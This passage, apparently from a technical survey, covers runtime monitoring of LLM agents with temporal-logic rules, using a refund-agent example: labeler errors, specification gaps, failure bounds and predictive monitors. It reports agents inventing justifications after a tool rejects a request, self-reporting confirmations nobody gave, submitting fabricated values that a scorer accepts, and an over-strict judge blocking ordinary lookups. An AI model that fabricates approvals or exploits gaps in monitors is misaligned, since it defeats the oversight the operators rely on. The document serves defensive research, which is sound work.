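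The second mistake caused false alarms because the keyword "transaction", meant to find payments, also matched tools that only list past transactions. Excluding read-only tools reduced the share of harmless runs flagged from 32.5% to 29.3% and barely changed detection, which went from 70.2% to 70.1%. Inspecting the formulas could not have revealed either mistake.

The labeler also fails on the study's own worked example, a chain from STAC, which contains only attacks. The agent calls `confirm_for_deletion` and then `delete`. The labeler counts the first call as an approval because its name contains "confirm", so the monitor reports no violation and misses the attack. The labeler ignores the call's result, so the verdict would be the same if the answer had been no.

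### Traces without approvals or times

The rate of false alarms is also high because few traces contain an explicit approval, which a better labeler would not change. The researchers found explicit approvals in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs, six of the 483 STAC chains and two of the 571 R-Judge records. When a trace contains no approval, the rule "no payment without approval" amounts to "no payment", and a list of forbidden words would give the same verdicts as temporal logic.

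AgentDojo runs cannot include user approval of the agent's proposals, because the user sends only one message, at the start. STAC has several user messages per chain. A loose keyword search of those messages finds approval language in 70 chains, but only three of those chains have it before the harmful step, where it could have counted as permission.

None of the three benchmarks records real times either, so a rule such as "export data only within 24 hours of consent" cannot be tested on them. Kekatos and colleagues showed that MonPoly handles such rules, but they used logs they wrote themselves, so the result is evidence about the engine rather than about agents. They propose that future benchmarks record twelve fields for every event, including a timestamp, an approval number, the source of the data and the state before and after the action.

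Where the trace did contain useful history, the rules became more precise. On the banking tasks, the researchers replaced "flag every payment without approval" with "flag every payment to a payee who is not in earlier account data". The share of harmless runs flagged fell from 44% to 24%, while detection fell less, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

But the new proposition, "this payee is known", depends on where the data came from, and content from outsiders could corrupt that label. The researchers repaired the case they tested by accepting a payee as known only if a lookup the agent had actually made returned the name. The repair did not reduce detection or add false alarms. On runs without such interference, the original and repaired versions gave identical results, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown that the original was unsafe.

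### Language models as labelers

Language models avoid the crude mistakes of keyword lists. Alamdari and colleagues measured the accuracy of six models as labelers in three simulated environments. In a text game about science experiments, the models scored 98% to 99%. In a cooking game, the smallest model scored 87% and the others 98% or 99%. In a logistics domain with trucks and packages, all six scored between 77% and 79%.

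The researchers call the models highly effective at this task, but whether they are accurate enough depends on the use. If errors are independent, about 22% of runs with 12 labels contain at least one wrong label at 98% accuracy, and about 95% do at 78% accuracy. The published figures do not separate false approvals from false alarms, so they do not provide the error rate that a guarantee needs. In the logistics domain, the largest models did no better than the smallest, so the difficulty may lie in the descriptions of the events. If the models also make the same mistakes, a second model would be a poor check on the first.

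The same study gives a good reason to keep the logic separate from the language model. Models looked for rule violations in logs, either alone as judges or as labelers for a temporal-logic monitor. Small models with the monitor did better than the largest models alone. Giving the judges perfect labels did not reliably help them, which suggests that they had trouble with the order of events rather than with identifying the events. But the study defined the correct answers as the monitor's own verdicts on perfect labels, so the monitor could lose points only through labeling errors.

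For MENTOR, Anand and colleagues varied the labeler and measured how often agents completed their tasks while following the manual. Open-weight models did poorly as labelers, while even a small commercial model, gpt-4.1-mini, was satisfactory. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on labels from gpt-4.1 in one domain. The trained model matched the commercial model's performance in other domains.

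This is useful for choosing a labeler, but compliance is an indirect measure of the labeler's errors. A false approval lowers the score only if the agent then makes a forbidden call, and a false alarm lowers it only if the agent fails to recover. A cautious agent can therefore score well even with a bad labeler. The small model may also learn gpt-4.1's mistakes, since it is trained on gpt-4.1's labels. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the labeler adds variability and suggest studying how far fixed code could replace it.

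### Who can make a proposition true

A labeler can read an event correctly and still produce a false approval if the event came from the wrong source. τ-bench requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before certain actions. To represent this in the trace, Kamath and colleagues added a tool named `action_confirmed`, which records the customer's approval and has no other effect. They added it to the agent's own tools, so the agent presumably calls it.

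If so, the proposition means "the agent has reported a confirmation", not "the customer has confirmed". An agent that misreads the customer, or never asks, can call the tool and proceed. The trace still complies, and the run counts towards Agent-C's 100% conformance. The rule may still help, because it forces the agent to take a separate step and leaves a record for auditors, but it cannot guarantee that the customer agreed.

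Agents do make such unfounded claims. In one of MENTOR's test tasks, the user asks for a business-class flight, which the company's manual allows only for an urgent reason. When the booking tool rejected the request with a message that mentioned this exception, agents without a monitor often made up an urgent reason and tried again. DynaGuard's language-model judge blocked the invented reason in ten runs and allowed it in two. MENTOR takes the reason from the user's original request, so the agent cannot add one later. An agent tried to do so in only one run, and MENTOR blocked the booking.

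The same approach could work for confirmations. Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs and found that in 52.5% of them the user explicitly gave permission before the agent changed anything. Each time, the user was replying to an agent message with no tool call, as one would expect if the agent had stopped to ask. A labeler could therefore set the proposition from the customer's own words. It would sometimes misread them, but the shop can measure how often. If the labeler relied on the agent's reports instead, testing how well it reads them would not show whether they are true.

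For each proposition that permits an action, the shop should list every person and program that can make it true. If the agent is on the list, the shop should find another source or rename the proposition, for example to "agent reports confirmation", to make clear that it records only the agent's claim.

### Approvals that need little interpretation

The most effective remedy is to replace free text with fixed fields, so that no one has to interpret it. The supervisor could choose "grant" or "refuse" in a form, and `request_approval` could return the order number, the amount and a status that is always "granted", "refused" or "pending". The labeler would then compare exact values and could not label "approval pending" as an approval. The supervisor could still choose the wrong option, but the labeler would not add errors of its own.

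A structured field is trustworthy only if the agent and outsiders cannot write to it. The approval service can prevent this by digitally signing the order, the amount, an expiry time and a unique approval number. The monitor checks the signature before it sets approved(o) to true, and accepts each number only once. A changed amount or an invented approval then fails the check. This protection requires that neither the agent nor any script it can run has access to the signing key, and that the approval service signs only what a supervisor has decided.

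Some approvals will still arrive as free text, perhaps because a supplier answers by email. The labeler should be able to return "unclear" for these, and the monitor should treat that as "not approved". The agent can ask again, so an "unclear" label only causes a delay. A shop can lower the false-approval rate further by requiring two labelers to agree. If each has a rate of 0.5% and their errors are independent, the combined rate is 0.0025%, but if both misread the same sentences, it stays at 0.5%. The shop has to test the two labelers together to find out which figure is closer to the actual rate.

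An unclear result must not automatically count as "false" for every proposition. One of MENTOR's example rules forbids flights on a route once a distance check has returned less than 500 km. If the labeler gives the result no label, "the distance is short" remains false and the rule permits the flight. The rule could instead forbid flights until a check shows that the distance is at least 500 km. A missing label would then block the booking, and the agent could repeat the check.

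## Look for gaps in the specification

Even with a perfect labeler, rule 1 lets the refund agent use one approval to refund order 17 twice. The fourth condition of layer two, that the specification has no gaps, rules out such cases. Testing the software cannot show that this condition holds, because it depends on what the shop wants.

### Why no proof can show completeness

Let *H* be the set of runs that the shop would regard as harmful, and let Φ be the specification. Φ is complete if:

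> for every run ρ in *H*, the trace α(ρ) violates Φ

Proving that every trace with a harm in *H* violates Φ requires formal statements of both *H* and Φ. Φ is a formula, but *H* exists only in the intentions of the people who run the shop. They could write a formula *H*′ for harm, such as "the total refunded for an order exceeds the total approved". Software could then prove that every trace satisfying *H*′ violates Φ. But the proof would not show that *H*′ covers everything in *H*. This *H*′ misses, for example, a refund of the right amount to the wrong account. They could extend it to cover that case, but a proof still would not show that no other harms are missing.

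Parts of *H* may be undecided. For example, the owners may never have discussed whether an approval from March still covers a refund in June.

Showing that a specification is incomplete is much easier than showing that it is complete, because one harmful run that complies with it is enough. Most of the checks below search for such a run or for another visible fault, so a specification that passes them all may still have gaps.

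### Five faults

| Fault | Example in the refund shop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | No rule limits an approval to one refund | The agent refunds order 17 twice |
| Mistranslation | The writer misplaces a bracket in rule 1: ¬(refund(o) W approved(o)) | Almost every run complies |
| Vacuous rule | The shop renames `issue_refund`, but the definition of refund(o) still uses the old name | refund(o) is never true, so every run satisfies both rules |
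| Conflict | Rule 2 requires a receipt, and another rule forbids receipts after an email opt-out | The agent has no compliant way to refund these customers |
| Inexpressible rule | The shop wants refunds only for items that are back in the warehouse, but no tool reads the warehouse records | The writer drops the rule or relies on the customer's word |

The misplaced bracket is easy to overlook. In rule 1, "not" applies only to refund(o), but in the faulty version it applies to the whole statement "refund(o) is true at every event until an approval". If a run starts with a lookup, its first event is neither a refund nor an approval, so the statement is already false and its negation is true. The monitor therefore reports *permanently true* after one event and allows every refund that follows.

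To express the warehouse rule, the shop has to give the monitor more information. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a similar case in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*. An agent runs a script called `audit.py`, which creates a forbidden directory that a later step deletes. The log shows only that the script ran, so no rule about logged calls can refer to the directory. Their evaluation system also inspects files during the run, and its rules can refer to what it finds.

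### How people misread temporal logic

Mistranslation is common even among people who know the logic. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing temporal logic in a talk and nobody in the partly trained audience noticed. Over two years they ran four rounds of tests, with 90, 57 and 11 students from a university logic course and 29 researchers. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a trace satisfied a formula.

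Participants made errors in all three tasks, most often when turning English into a formula, which is what the author of a specification does. The researchers made errors similar to the students', although 22 of the 29 researchers worked at least partly in formal methods. Participants could not test their formulas on examples, so authors with good tools may do better. But the test formulas were short and described things like a panel with three coloured lights, and real policies are longer.

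### Checks that software can run

*Satisfiability*, whether any trace satisfies all the rules together, takes the least computation to check. If no trace does, a solver can extract a conflict core, a set of rules that contradict each other but would become consistent if any one were removed. ContrAgent, the system by Xiao and colleagues, lists every such core. It reports a core as a conflict only if the assumptions of its contracts can all hold at the same time, since otherwise those contracts never apply together.

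The rules on receipts and opt-outs pass this check, but the shop can find their conflict by adding to the query a scenario in which a customer opts out and later gets a refund. The solver then finds no compliant run, and the core contains the two rules and the scenario. A satisfiability check cannot reveal a missing rule, since even an empty specification passes because every trace satisfies it.

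*Vacuity tests* check for rules that hold for the wrong reason. In the simplest version, the shop counts how often each proposition was true in last month's logs. If refund(o) was never true in a month with 400 refunds, its definition is wrong. A stronger version replaces part of a formula with a constant and checks whether any verdict changes. This test also exposes the misbracketed rule, because nothing after the first lookup affects that rule's verdict. But the correct rule 1 passes both versions and still permits the second refund.

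Checking the specification against a second formal statement can reveal some missing rules. Someone writes a property that should follow from the specification, and a solver looks for a trace that satisfies the specification but not the property. In the shop example, the property could be "an order never has more refunds than approvals", and the solver would return a run with one approval, two refunds and a receipt.

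Aviation provides good evidence for this method. In *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, Baumeister, Dauer and colleagues applied it to ten monitor specifications based on interviews with engineers at the German Aerospace Center. The specifications had already been tested on log files and in simulations, and their authors considered them correct. The solver still found errors in five, which the researchers say would have led to undetected failures.

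One monitor was supposed to warn the operator when the remaining fuel fell below 50%, 25% and 10%. It calculated the fuel *used* instead, so it treated a full tank as almost empty. The added property required that once the fuel was below a level, it stayed below that level. The faulty calculation violated this because the fuel used increases during a flight.

In another specification, the monitor classified each of two sensors as trusted if its score was at least 50%. If both scored exactly 50%, it classified both as trusted, although the aircraft could use only one. The specification had no rule for a tie, so the researchers suggest giving one sensor priority.

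The solver only compares one formal statement with another, so it cannot detect a harm that nobody wrote down. Baumeister and colleagues also take the user's assumptions about the inputs as valid. They suggest that one person write the specification and another the properties, so that the same misunderstanding is less likely to appear in both.

### Checks that need a person

*Example traces* let people judge a specification without reading formulas. A supervisor marks short runs as acceptable or unacceptable, and software compares these answers with the formula's verdicts. A run with an unapproved refund would expose the misplaced bracket. If the supervisor cannot judge a run without knowing whether the item was returned, the shop has found a rule that its propositions cannot express. The method depends on which examples are chosen, so the double refund goes unnoticed unless someone includes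 it.

*Mutation* tests whether the examples are thorough. Software makes a small change to a rule, such as replacing W with U, and evaluates all the examples again. If no verdict changes, the examples do not test that part of the rule. A solver can then find a run on which the two versions differ. Here it would be a run with no approval and no refund, which complies under W but not under U. The supervisor can then say which verdict is right. Mutation produces only variants of existing rules, so the warehouse rule will not be among them.

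*Translation back into plain language* gives reviewers a sentence to compare with the original policy. ContrAgent's pipeline does this for every formula. If the sentence for rule 1 reads "no refund until any order has an approval", a reviewer can see that the rule no longer treats each order separately. But a language model may write what the author meant instead of what the formula means. For example, it could translate the misbracketed rule as "no refund before approval". Fixed templates for each operator avoid this but produce clumsy sentences. Checking the formula directly is no more reliable, given the reading errors that Greenman and colleagues found. A back-translation also won't contain any rule that the specification lacks.

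### When language models write the rules

MENTOR, the system by Anand and colleagues, automates the work with example traces. Three language-model agents turn a company manual into rules:

1. The translator writes formulas from the manual and the list of tools.
2. The evaluator writes test traces from the manual and labels each as compliant or not.
3. Ordinary software compares the formulas' verdicts with these labels and returns any disagreements to the translator, which revises the formulas or disputes a label.
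4. The orchestrator settles the remaining disputes by going back to the manual.

The loop ends when formulas and labels agree, or after a fixed number of rounds. Anand and colleagues state that agreement is some evidence that the rules match the manual but "does not prove that it captures every requirement correctly". The translator and the evaluator read the same manual, and in the main experiments Claude Opus 5 did all the translation work. If it misreads a sentence the same way in both roles, the formulas and labels will agree on the wrong reading and the test will miss the error.

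Fu and colleagues also had a model write temporal-logic formulas describing what an agent must do to complete a task. When one of the 956 formulas failed on a run that seemed successful, the model reconsidered that formula. The researchers then spot-checked the results by hand and revised 128 formulas (13%), mostly for being too strict.

That loop is better at finding formulas that are too strict than ones that are too weak. When a formula rejects a good run, the rejection prompts the model to revise it, but a formula that is too weak accepts every good run, so nothing prompts a revision. Weak formulas are the dangerous ones for safety rules, so the test set needs plenty of runs that the rules should reject.

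The choice of model to write the rules can matter a great deal. Anand and colleagues compared rules from several models by measuring how often an agent succeeded in all three runs of a task. On Operations, a set of 47 workplace tasks such as installing software, the agent Qwen3-8B did so on 64% of tasks with rules from Claude Opus 5 and 68% with rules from gpt-5.5, but only 34% with rules from Claude Sonnet. The researchers conclude that the loop needs strong models. Their retail results support this less clearly, since Sonnet's rules gave 46% and those of the other two models 39%, a difference within the margin of error.

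### Prohibitions and permissions

Rules 1 and 2 restrict a few actions and allow everything else. A specification can also work the other way round, listing what the agent may do and refusing the rest. For the shop, such a list could be:

- `lookup_order`, for the current customer's orders
- `request_approval`, for the same orders
- `issue_refund`, if an unused approval covers this order and this exact amount
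- `send_receipt`, for an order that has a refund

"Every call is on the list" is a safety property that only calls can violate, so layer one covers it. The two kinds of specification treat the same actions differently:

| Course of action | Rules 1 and 2 | List of permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| A script pays a customer | allowed | refused |
| The agent gives store credit through a tool that the shop added last week | allowed | refused until someone adds the tool to the list |
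| The agent uses one approval for two refunds | allowed | refused |
| A script counts late parcels | allowed | refused, although harmless |
| The agent refunds an approved order whose item never came back | allowed | allowed |

When the monitor denies by default, many gaps in the specification lead to blocked work, which is safer and makes the gaps easier to find. An employee who needs the parcel count will complain the same day if the monitor refuses a harmless script, but the shop may not know that the monitor allowed a harmful one until the accounts fail to balance.

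A permission can still be too broad, as the last row shows. If the entry for `issue_refund` required only *some* earlier approval, the double refund would be possible again. In their travel tests, Anand and colleagues found a similarly loose condition in the rules of Progent, an earlier monitor. The rules required the travel class to be economy, business or first, so they allowed business-class requests that the company manual forbade.

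The list also doesn't cover omissions, so the shop still needs rule 2 to require receipts. If the list blocks too much, the shop will be under pressure to widen it. Allowing all scripts would end the complaints about parcel counts, but it would also let the agent reach the payment service again. The shop should check a new permission at least as carefully as a new prohibition, because an error in the permission can allow harm.

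### Gaps in the tests themselves

A benchmark's scorer also applies a specification, which can have gaps. Anand and colleagues found one in SOP-Bench (a different benchmark from SOPBench). In its patient-intake tasks, the agent should look up details such as a patient's insurance status and pass them to a registration tool. But the simulated tool ignores its inputs and always returns the correct stored answer. Because the scorer checks only that answer, an agent can submit invented values and still succeed.

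Of the runs that the scorer counted as successful, 68% of Qwen3-8B's and 48% of Llama 3.1's had inputs that did not match the lookups. There were no such runs with MENTOR's text-based monitor, because one of its rules requires the values to match. Anand and colleagues therefore left SOP-Bench out of their main results.

Those main results use Pass^5, the share of tasks on which all five runs succeed. The table shows results for the two commercial agents on the four domains of the MANTRA benchmark.

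| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch (treating patients) | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| τ²-retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| τ²-airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Each domain has 43 to 57 tasks, and the standard errors are five to eight percentage points, so some of the individual gains could be chance, though all eight go in the same direction. The scores come from the benchmark's own evaluator, not the monitor's rules, so a gap in those rules can lower the scores. This makes the scores more informative about the rules than Agent-C's 100% conformance. But the evaluator and the rules are not fully separate, because the same four researchers built MANTRA.

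Pass^5 counts a task as failed if at least one of its five runs breaks a rule or never finishes, so a score of 77% does not mean that the agent broke the manual on 23% of tasks. In single runs on Operations, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 72% of the time without MENTOR and 82% with it. A run may fail because a rule is missing, a label is wrong, or the agent ignored the monitor's advice until it ran out of calls, and neither measure distinguishes these causes.

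### How much of a policy the rules cover

Xiao and colleagues report compliance and task completion separately. In their live test on SOPBench, ContrAgent's safety (the share of forbidden requests handled correctly) was 98%, with almost no drop in success on permitted requests. Using a second language model to judge every call also gave 98% safety, but success on permitted requests fell to 24%. With a weaker agent, gemini-2.5-flash-lite, safety stayed at 98% under ContrAgent but dropped from 94% to 45% when the procedure was in the agent's prompt instead.

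Safety was 100% in six of the seven domains and 83% in the university domain. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the benchmark's scorer, which checks only the outcome. They explain that after a refusal, the agent makes a permitted change to a different target, and the scorer cannot distinguish this from the forbidden change. If they are right, the 83% reflects a gap in the scorer rather than in the rules.

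A second test was less favourable to the rules. Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded SOPBench runs that contained violations, from 23 models, and the rules caught 75.1% of them. Correcting the proposition with the most influence on the verdicts raised this only to 75.4%, so they conclude that nearly all of the remaining misses are due to missing coverage rather than wrong labels. For gemini-2.5-flash, the agent in the live test, the rules caught only 54.7% of 95 recorded violations.

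The live agent's violations may have been more obvious than the recorded agents' violations. The live agent didn't have the procedure in its prompt. If the recorded agents did, they probably avoided the obvious violations and committed mostly subtle ones. Either way, the 98% figure describes one agent on one set of tasks, not the share of possible violations that the rules cover.

Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 rules for τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. They included only policy rules that a monitor can check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and left out those that need facts from the database. A run that satisfies all 37 may therefore still break the policy. Kamath and colleagues could express the kind of rule left out here because their monitor reads the stored data.

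The same library shows that breaking a rule is not always harmful. Claude 3.7 reached the correct final database state in all four runs on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. The share of tasks on which it did so without breaking any of the 37 rules was 0% in all three domains. Almost all of its successful runs broke one rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. If that rule is excluded, this second share rises to 59% in retail, 26% in airline and 19% in telecom. A shop should therefore report compliance with rules about form separately from compliance with rules about money, instead of combining them in one figure.

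### The case for an incomplete specification

A shop that can't show its specification is complete might use a language model to judge each call by common sense, since a model can flag harms that nobody listed. But the model's own gaps are hard to find and even harder to fix. In one of Anand and colleagues' airline tests, the judge DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, because it treated all of them as needing the user's confirmation, which the manual requires only for some actions. If the faulty condition had been in a written rule, someone could have found and corrected it.

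Language-model judges also respond to changes that should not matter. Fu and colleagues gave a judge the same runs after adding a misleading summary, shortening the log or removing the agent's stated reasons. On about a quarter of the tasks, at least one of these changes reversed the judge's security verdict. The verdicts from the temporal-logic formulas never changed, as expected, because the formulas refer to recorded events and files, not summaries.

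If a rule is wrong, the monitor makes the same mistake every time, and an agent that searches for gaps can exploit it repeatedly. The advantage of a rule is that the shop can repair it. After discovering the double refund, the shop can limit each approval to one payment, replay old logs to find earlier cases, and check how many legitimate refunds the new rule would have blocked. The correction then applies to every later run, whichever model the agent uses. This doesn't recover the first double refund, so for losses that the shop cannot afford even once, it should deny by default instead of waiting to discover the gap.

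Some systems combine the two approaches. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* that people cannot list every safety rule in advance for a robot in an open environment. In their system, a trusted language model receives general rules, such as "do not block exits", and a map of the robot's surroundings. It writes temporal-logic rules for that place, and software changes the robot's plan to satisfy them. In tests with attackers, the system reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%. The rules are explicit, so an auditor can read them afterwards. But nobody reviews them before the robot acts, so any guarantee depends on the model having written the right rules for that place.

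## Put a probability on what cannot be proved

Layer two rules out harm only if its conditions always hold. But the labeler sometimes makes mistakes, and nobody can prove that a specification has no gaps. The shop can still limit how often harm occurs if it can limit how often each condition fails.

### Adding up the ways to fail

By layer two, an unauthorized refund cannot happen in a run in which the monitor works and all four conditions hold. Every run with such a refund must therefore contain a failure of mediation (M), the action abstraction (A), the labeler (L), the specification (S) or the monitor itself (E, for enforcement). It follows that

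> P(harm) ≤ P(M) + P(A) + P(L) + P(S) + P(E)

This is the *union bound*, which also gave the limit on the labeler's errors over a run. It holds even when the failures are related, as when one software update causes several at once.

The limits in this table are illustrative, not measurements:

| What fails in a run | Limit | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation: a payment bypasses the monitor | 0.02% | The payment service's records match the monitor's traces |
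| Abstraction: a call pays, but its event shows no payment | 0.03% | The same comparison |
| Labeler: a false approval | 0.10% | 2,995 random runs without a false approval |
| Monitor: it misjudges a call, or a refused call runs | 0.01% | Tests with deliberate violations |
| Specification: a harmful run complies | unknown | none |

The four known limits add up to 0.16%, so the bound on harm is 0.16% plus P(S). The shop knows only that P(S) is at most 100%, so it has no useful bound, however small the other four limits are. Leaving P(S) out would treat it as zero. If the agent uses one approval for two refunds in 1% of runs, P(S) is at least 1%, about six times the other four limits combined.

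The shop can get a usable number by narrowing the claim to unapproved refunds. Rule 1 forbids every refund for an order that no supervisor has approved, so P(S) is zero for that harm and the bound is 0.16%. The narrower claim no longer covers double refunds.

Alternatively, the shop can measure harm directly. If reviewers also find no harm in the 2,995 runs from the labeler's test and in the payment records for those runs, the same 0.1% limit applies to harm as a whole. The limit then covers harm from gaps in the specification, provided the reviewers recognize the harm when they see it. The shop can't tell from this measurement which condition is weakest, and it has to let the agent run before it can collect the evidence.

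If each of the four limits holds with 95% confidence, the union bound guarantees only 80% confidence that all four hold. For 95% confidence in their sum, the shop could test each limit at 98.75%, which raises the number of error-free runs required of the labeler from 2,995 to 4,380.

Some failures also persist from run to run. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the shop has overlooked a payment route, and that such a route would cause bad payments in 2% of runs. This adds 0.02% to the bound, or an average of two bad payments in 10,000 runs. But the actual number will probably be either zero or about 200, depending on whether the overlooked route exists.

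### Harm that becomes unavoidable early

These figures describe a deployment as a whole. Other monitors estimate the risk at each step of a run, so that they can intervene before the agent breaks a rule. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) shows why that can be necessary. In one example, a shopping agent has seven items worth $469.89 in its cart and a budget of $50, and it can remove five items before checkout. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. It had two removals left, but even removing the two most expensive remaining items would have left $50.99 worth of goods in the cart. The third removal therefore made the violation unavoidable, although the budget applied only at checkout.

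Prediction doesn't help enforce rule 1, because the agent can always comply by making no more calls. Prediction helps when refusing further actions leaves the danger in place, for example when a stove is on, a car is moving, or a customer has a refund but no receipt.

### How ProbGuard estimates the risk

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, estimate the risk with a discrete-time Markov chain. This is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another, where the next state depends only on the current one. Their system works in four steps:

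1. *Abstraction.* Experts choose yes-or-no predicates that matter for safety. For a household robot, these could be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each possible combination of answers is one state, and the experts mark the unsafe ones.
2. *Learning.* The agent performs its tasks many times before deployment, and software counts the moves between states. In one household example, the estimated probability of moving from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" to "stove on" is 31/184, or about 17%. The software normally adds one to the count of every possible move, so that a move missing from the sample doesn't get a probability of zero.
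3. *Prediction.* During a run, the monitor finds the current state and looks up P_safe, the probability that a run from this state never reaches an unsafe one.
4. *Intervention.* If P_safe is below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. A higher threshold makes the monitor stricter.

For the refund agent, the unsafe state could be "session over, refund paid, no confirmed receipt". Suppose that at each step after a payment, the receipt is confirmed with probability 90%, the session ends without one with probability 2%, and nothing changes with probability 8%. If a confirmed receipt closes the case, the probability *p* of a safe outcome satisfies

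> *p* = 0.90 + 0.08*p*, so *p* ≈ 97.8%

If the agent pays 70% of approved refunds and closes the other cases without paying, P_safe before the payment is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.978, or about 98.5%. With a threshold of 98%, the monitor warns only after the payment. With 99%, it warns before the payment, but for every approved refund, because they all share one state. To single out the risky ones, the shop would need another predicate, such as whether an email to the customer has bounced before.

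### What the learning bound covers

The theorem in *ProbGuard* states that the learned chain is *probably approximately correct*:

> Pr(|P_learned − P_true| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

P_learned is the probability of staying safe in the learned chain, and P_true is the same probability in the true chain. Wang and colleagues use ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so P_learned is within ten percentage points of P_true with 95% confidence over the choice of traces.

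The proof first shows that if the traces visit a state often enough, its estimated transition probabilities are probably close to the true ones, and a union bound extends this to all states at once. It then bounds how much these small errors can grow when many transitions are combined into one long-run probability. The growth factor depends on the chain and was between 1 and 481 in the household models, for which the theorem required between 530 and about 100,000 traces.

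In the driving models the factor was 10 million or more, because the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore used plain frequencies, without adding one to each count. This reduces the number of traces needed to between 185 and 1,016, but the bound is weaker. It covers only the one probability the monitor checks, and it treats any move missing from the traces as impossible, which is a risky assumption for rare accidents.

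An error of ten percentage points is also large compared with the 0.16% in the shop's sum. Reducing it to 0.1 points could take up to 10,000 times as many traces. If the shop only needs the overall rate of harm, counting harmful runs takes much less work than learning a chain, but a chain can also estimate the risk in the middle of a run.

The theorem bounds only the error from having a limited number of traces. It relies on three assumptions that more traces cannot verify by themselves:

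- *The abstraction is adequate.* If the predicates omit something relevant to the harm, the chain can be accurate about its own states and still give the wrong risk. Wang and colleagues state that the bound doesn't cover this error.
- *The Markov property holds.* The future may depend only on the current state. In the refund chain, every attempt to send a receipt has the same chance of success. But if the customer's address is wrong, every attempt fails, and a run with nine failed emails is in the same state as a run with none.
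- *The agent and its surroundings stay the same.* The traces come from before deployment, and ProbGuard doesn't update the chain afterwards. By default the test inputs are also drawn uniformly, which may not match what real users ask for.

### What the experiments found

The experiments used only 30 traces per scenario or task, fewer than the theorem requires. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the formal bound therefore doesn't apply to the chains in the experiments, which test whether the monitor is useful in practice.

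The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and performed tasks from SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of dangerous situations in the home.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stops the agent below θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stops the agent below θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stops the agent below θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stops the agent below θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
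| Warns the agent below θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting reduced unsafe runs by 94% but also reduced completed tasks by 82%. Warnings gave a better balance, with 65% fewer unsafe runs and 20% fewer completed tasks. The threshold is not a guarantee. With warnings and a threshold of 0.9, 14% of runs ended badly, which is more than the 10% maximum the threshold might suggest. A warning is only text in the prompt, and the agent can ignore it.

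In the driving tests, ProbGuard monitored Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with handwritten rules and contains no language model. It gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. The longest warning time, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, but at that threshold the monitor also raised a false alarm on every safe run, so the early warning is little evidence that it can predict violations. At θ = 0.3 there were no false alarms, and the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. One check takes about 0.1 seconds, so the shortest of these warnings came too late to use.

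### Sampling the agent's next steps

Alamdari and colleagues predict violations without learning a chain. Their monitor has the model generate several possible continuations of the current run, labels each one, and checks it against the temporal-logic rules. The share of continuations that break a rule is the estimated risk. In their experiments the monitor looked three steps ahead, and when the risk exceeded a threshold it used one of three remedies:

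- It generated five outputs and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It added the part of the rule that the agent still had to satisfy to the prompt.
- It replaced the output with one from the same model, prompted only to obey the rules.

The researchers ran each method 40 times in each of three simulated environments. For every combination of model and environment, at least one remedy reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. A developer would still have to find out which remedy works for their agent.

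This method uses the whole history of the run, so it doesn't need the Markov property. It also samples from the model currently in use, so replacing the model changes the estimates immediately. But the sampled continuations contain no new input from the environment. For the refund agent, they would show what the model might do next but not how the supervisor or the email service would respond.

Detecting rare violations also takes many sampled continuations. If none of ten continuations breaks a rule, the true risk could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 continuations with no violations, at every step where the monitor makes a prediction.

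### Asking whether recovery is still possible

Pandya and colleagues take their method from control theory, where engineers compute a *safe set*: all the states from which some course of action avoids failure forever. They define a margin ℓ(*s*) that measures how far state *s* is from failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in the budget. The value of a state is

> V = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ(*s*ₜ))

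V is the smallest margin the agent would reach if it did everything possible to avoid failure. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. The guardrail, ReGuard, estimates the corresponding value after each proposed action. It allows the action if the value is positive and otherwise substitutes a safer one.

MENTOR uses a game to answer a similar question about the agent's options, but it computes the answer from formulas. ReGuard trains a small language model by trial and error in a simulator to estimate the answer from a description of the situation. The exact value function would identify every state from which recovery is possible, but the learned one is an approximation with no proven error bound.

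When ReGuard steered a simulated car, 18.8% of runs failed. GPT-4o, given only instructions, failed in 68.2%, and a comparison system with access to the simulation's exact state failed in 13.2%. ReGuard's weakness was that it overestimated its ability to recover. It had flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its recovery attempt failed. In the shopping task, it stayed within budget for seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o.

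For the driving tests, Pandya and colleagues also trained another monitor to predict only whether the *next* action would cause a crash. Combining it with a separate recovery policy did not substantially improve the share of successful runs, because the monitor often intervened when a crash was already unavoidable.

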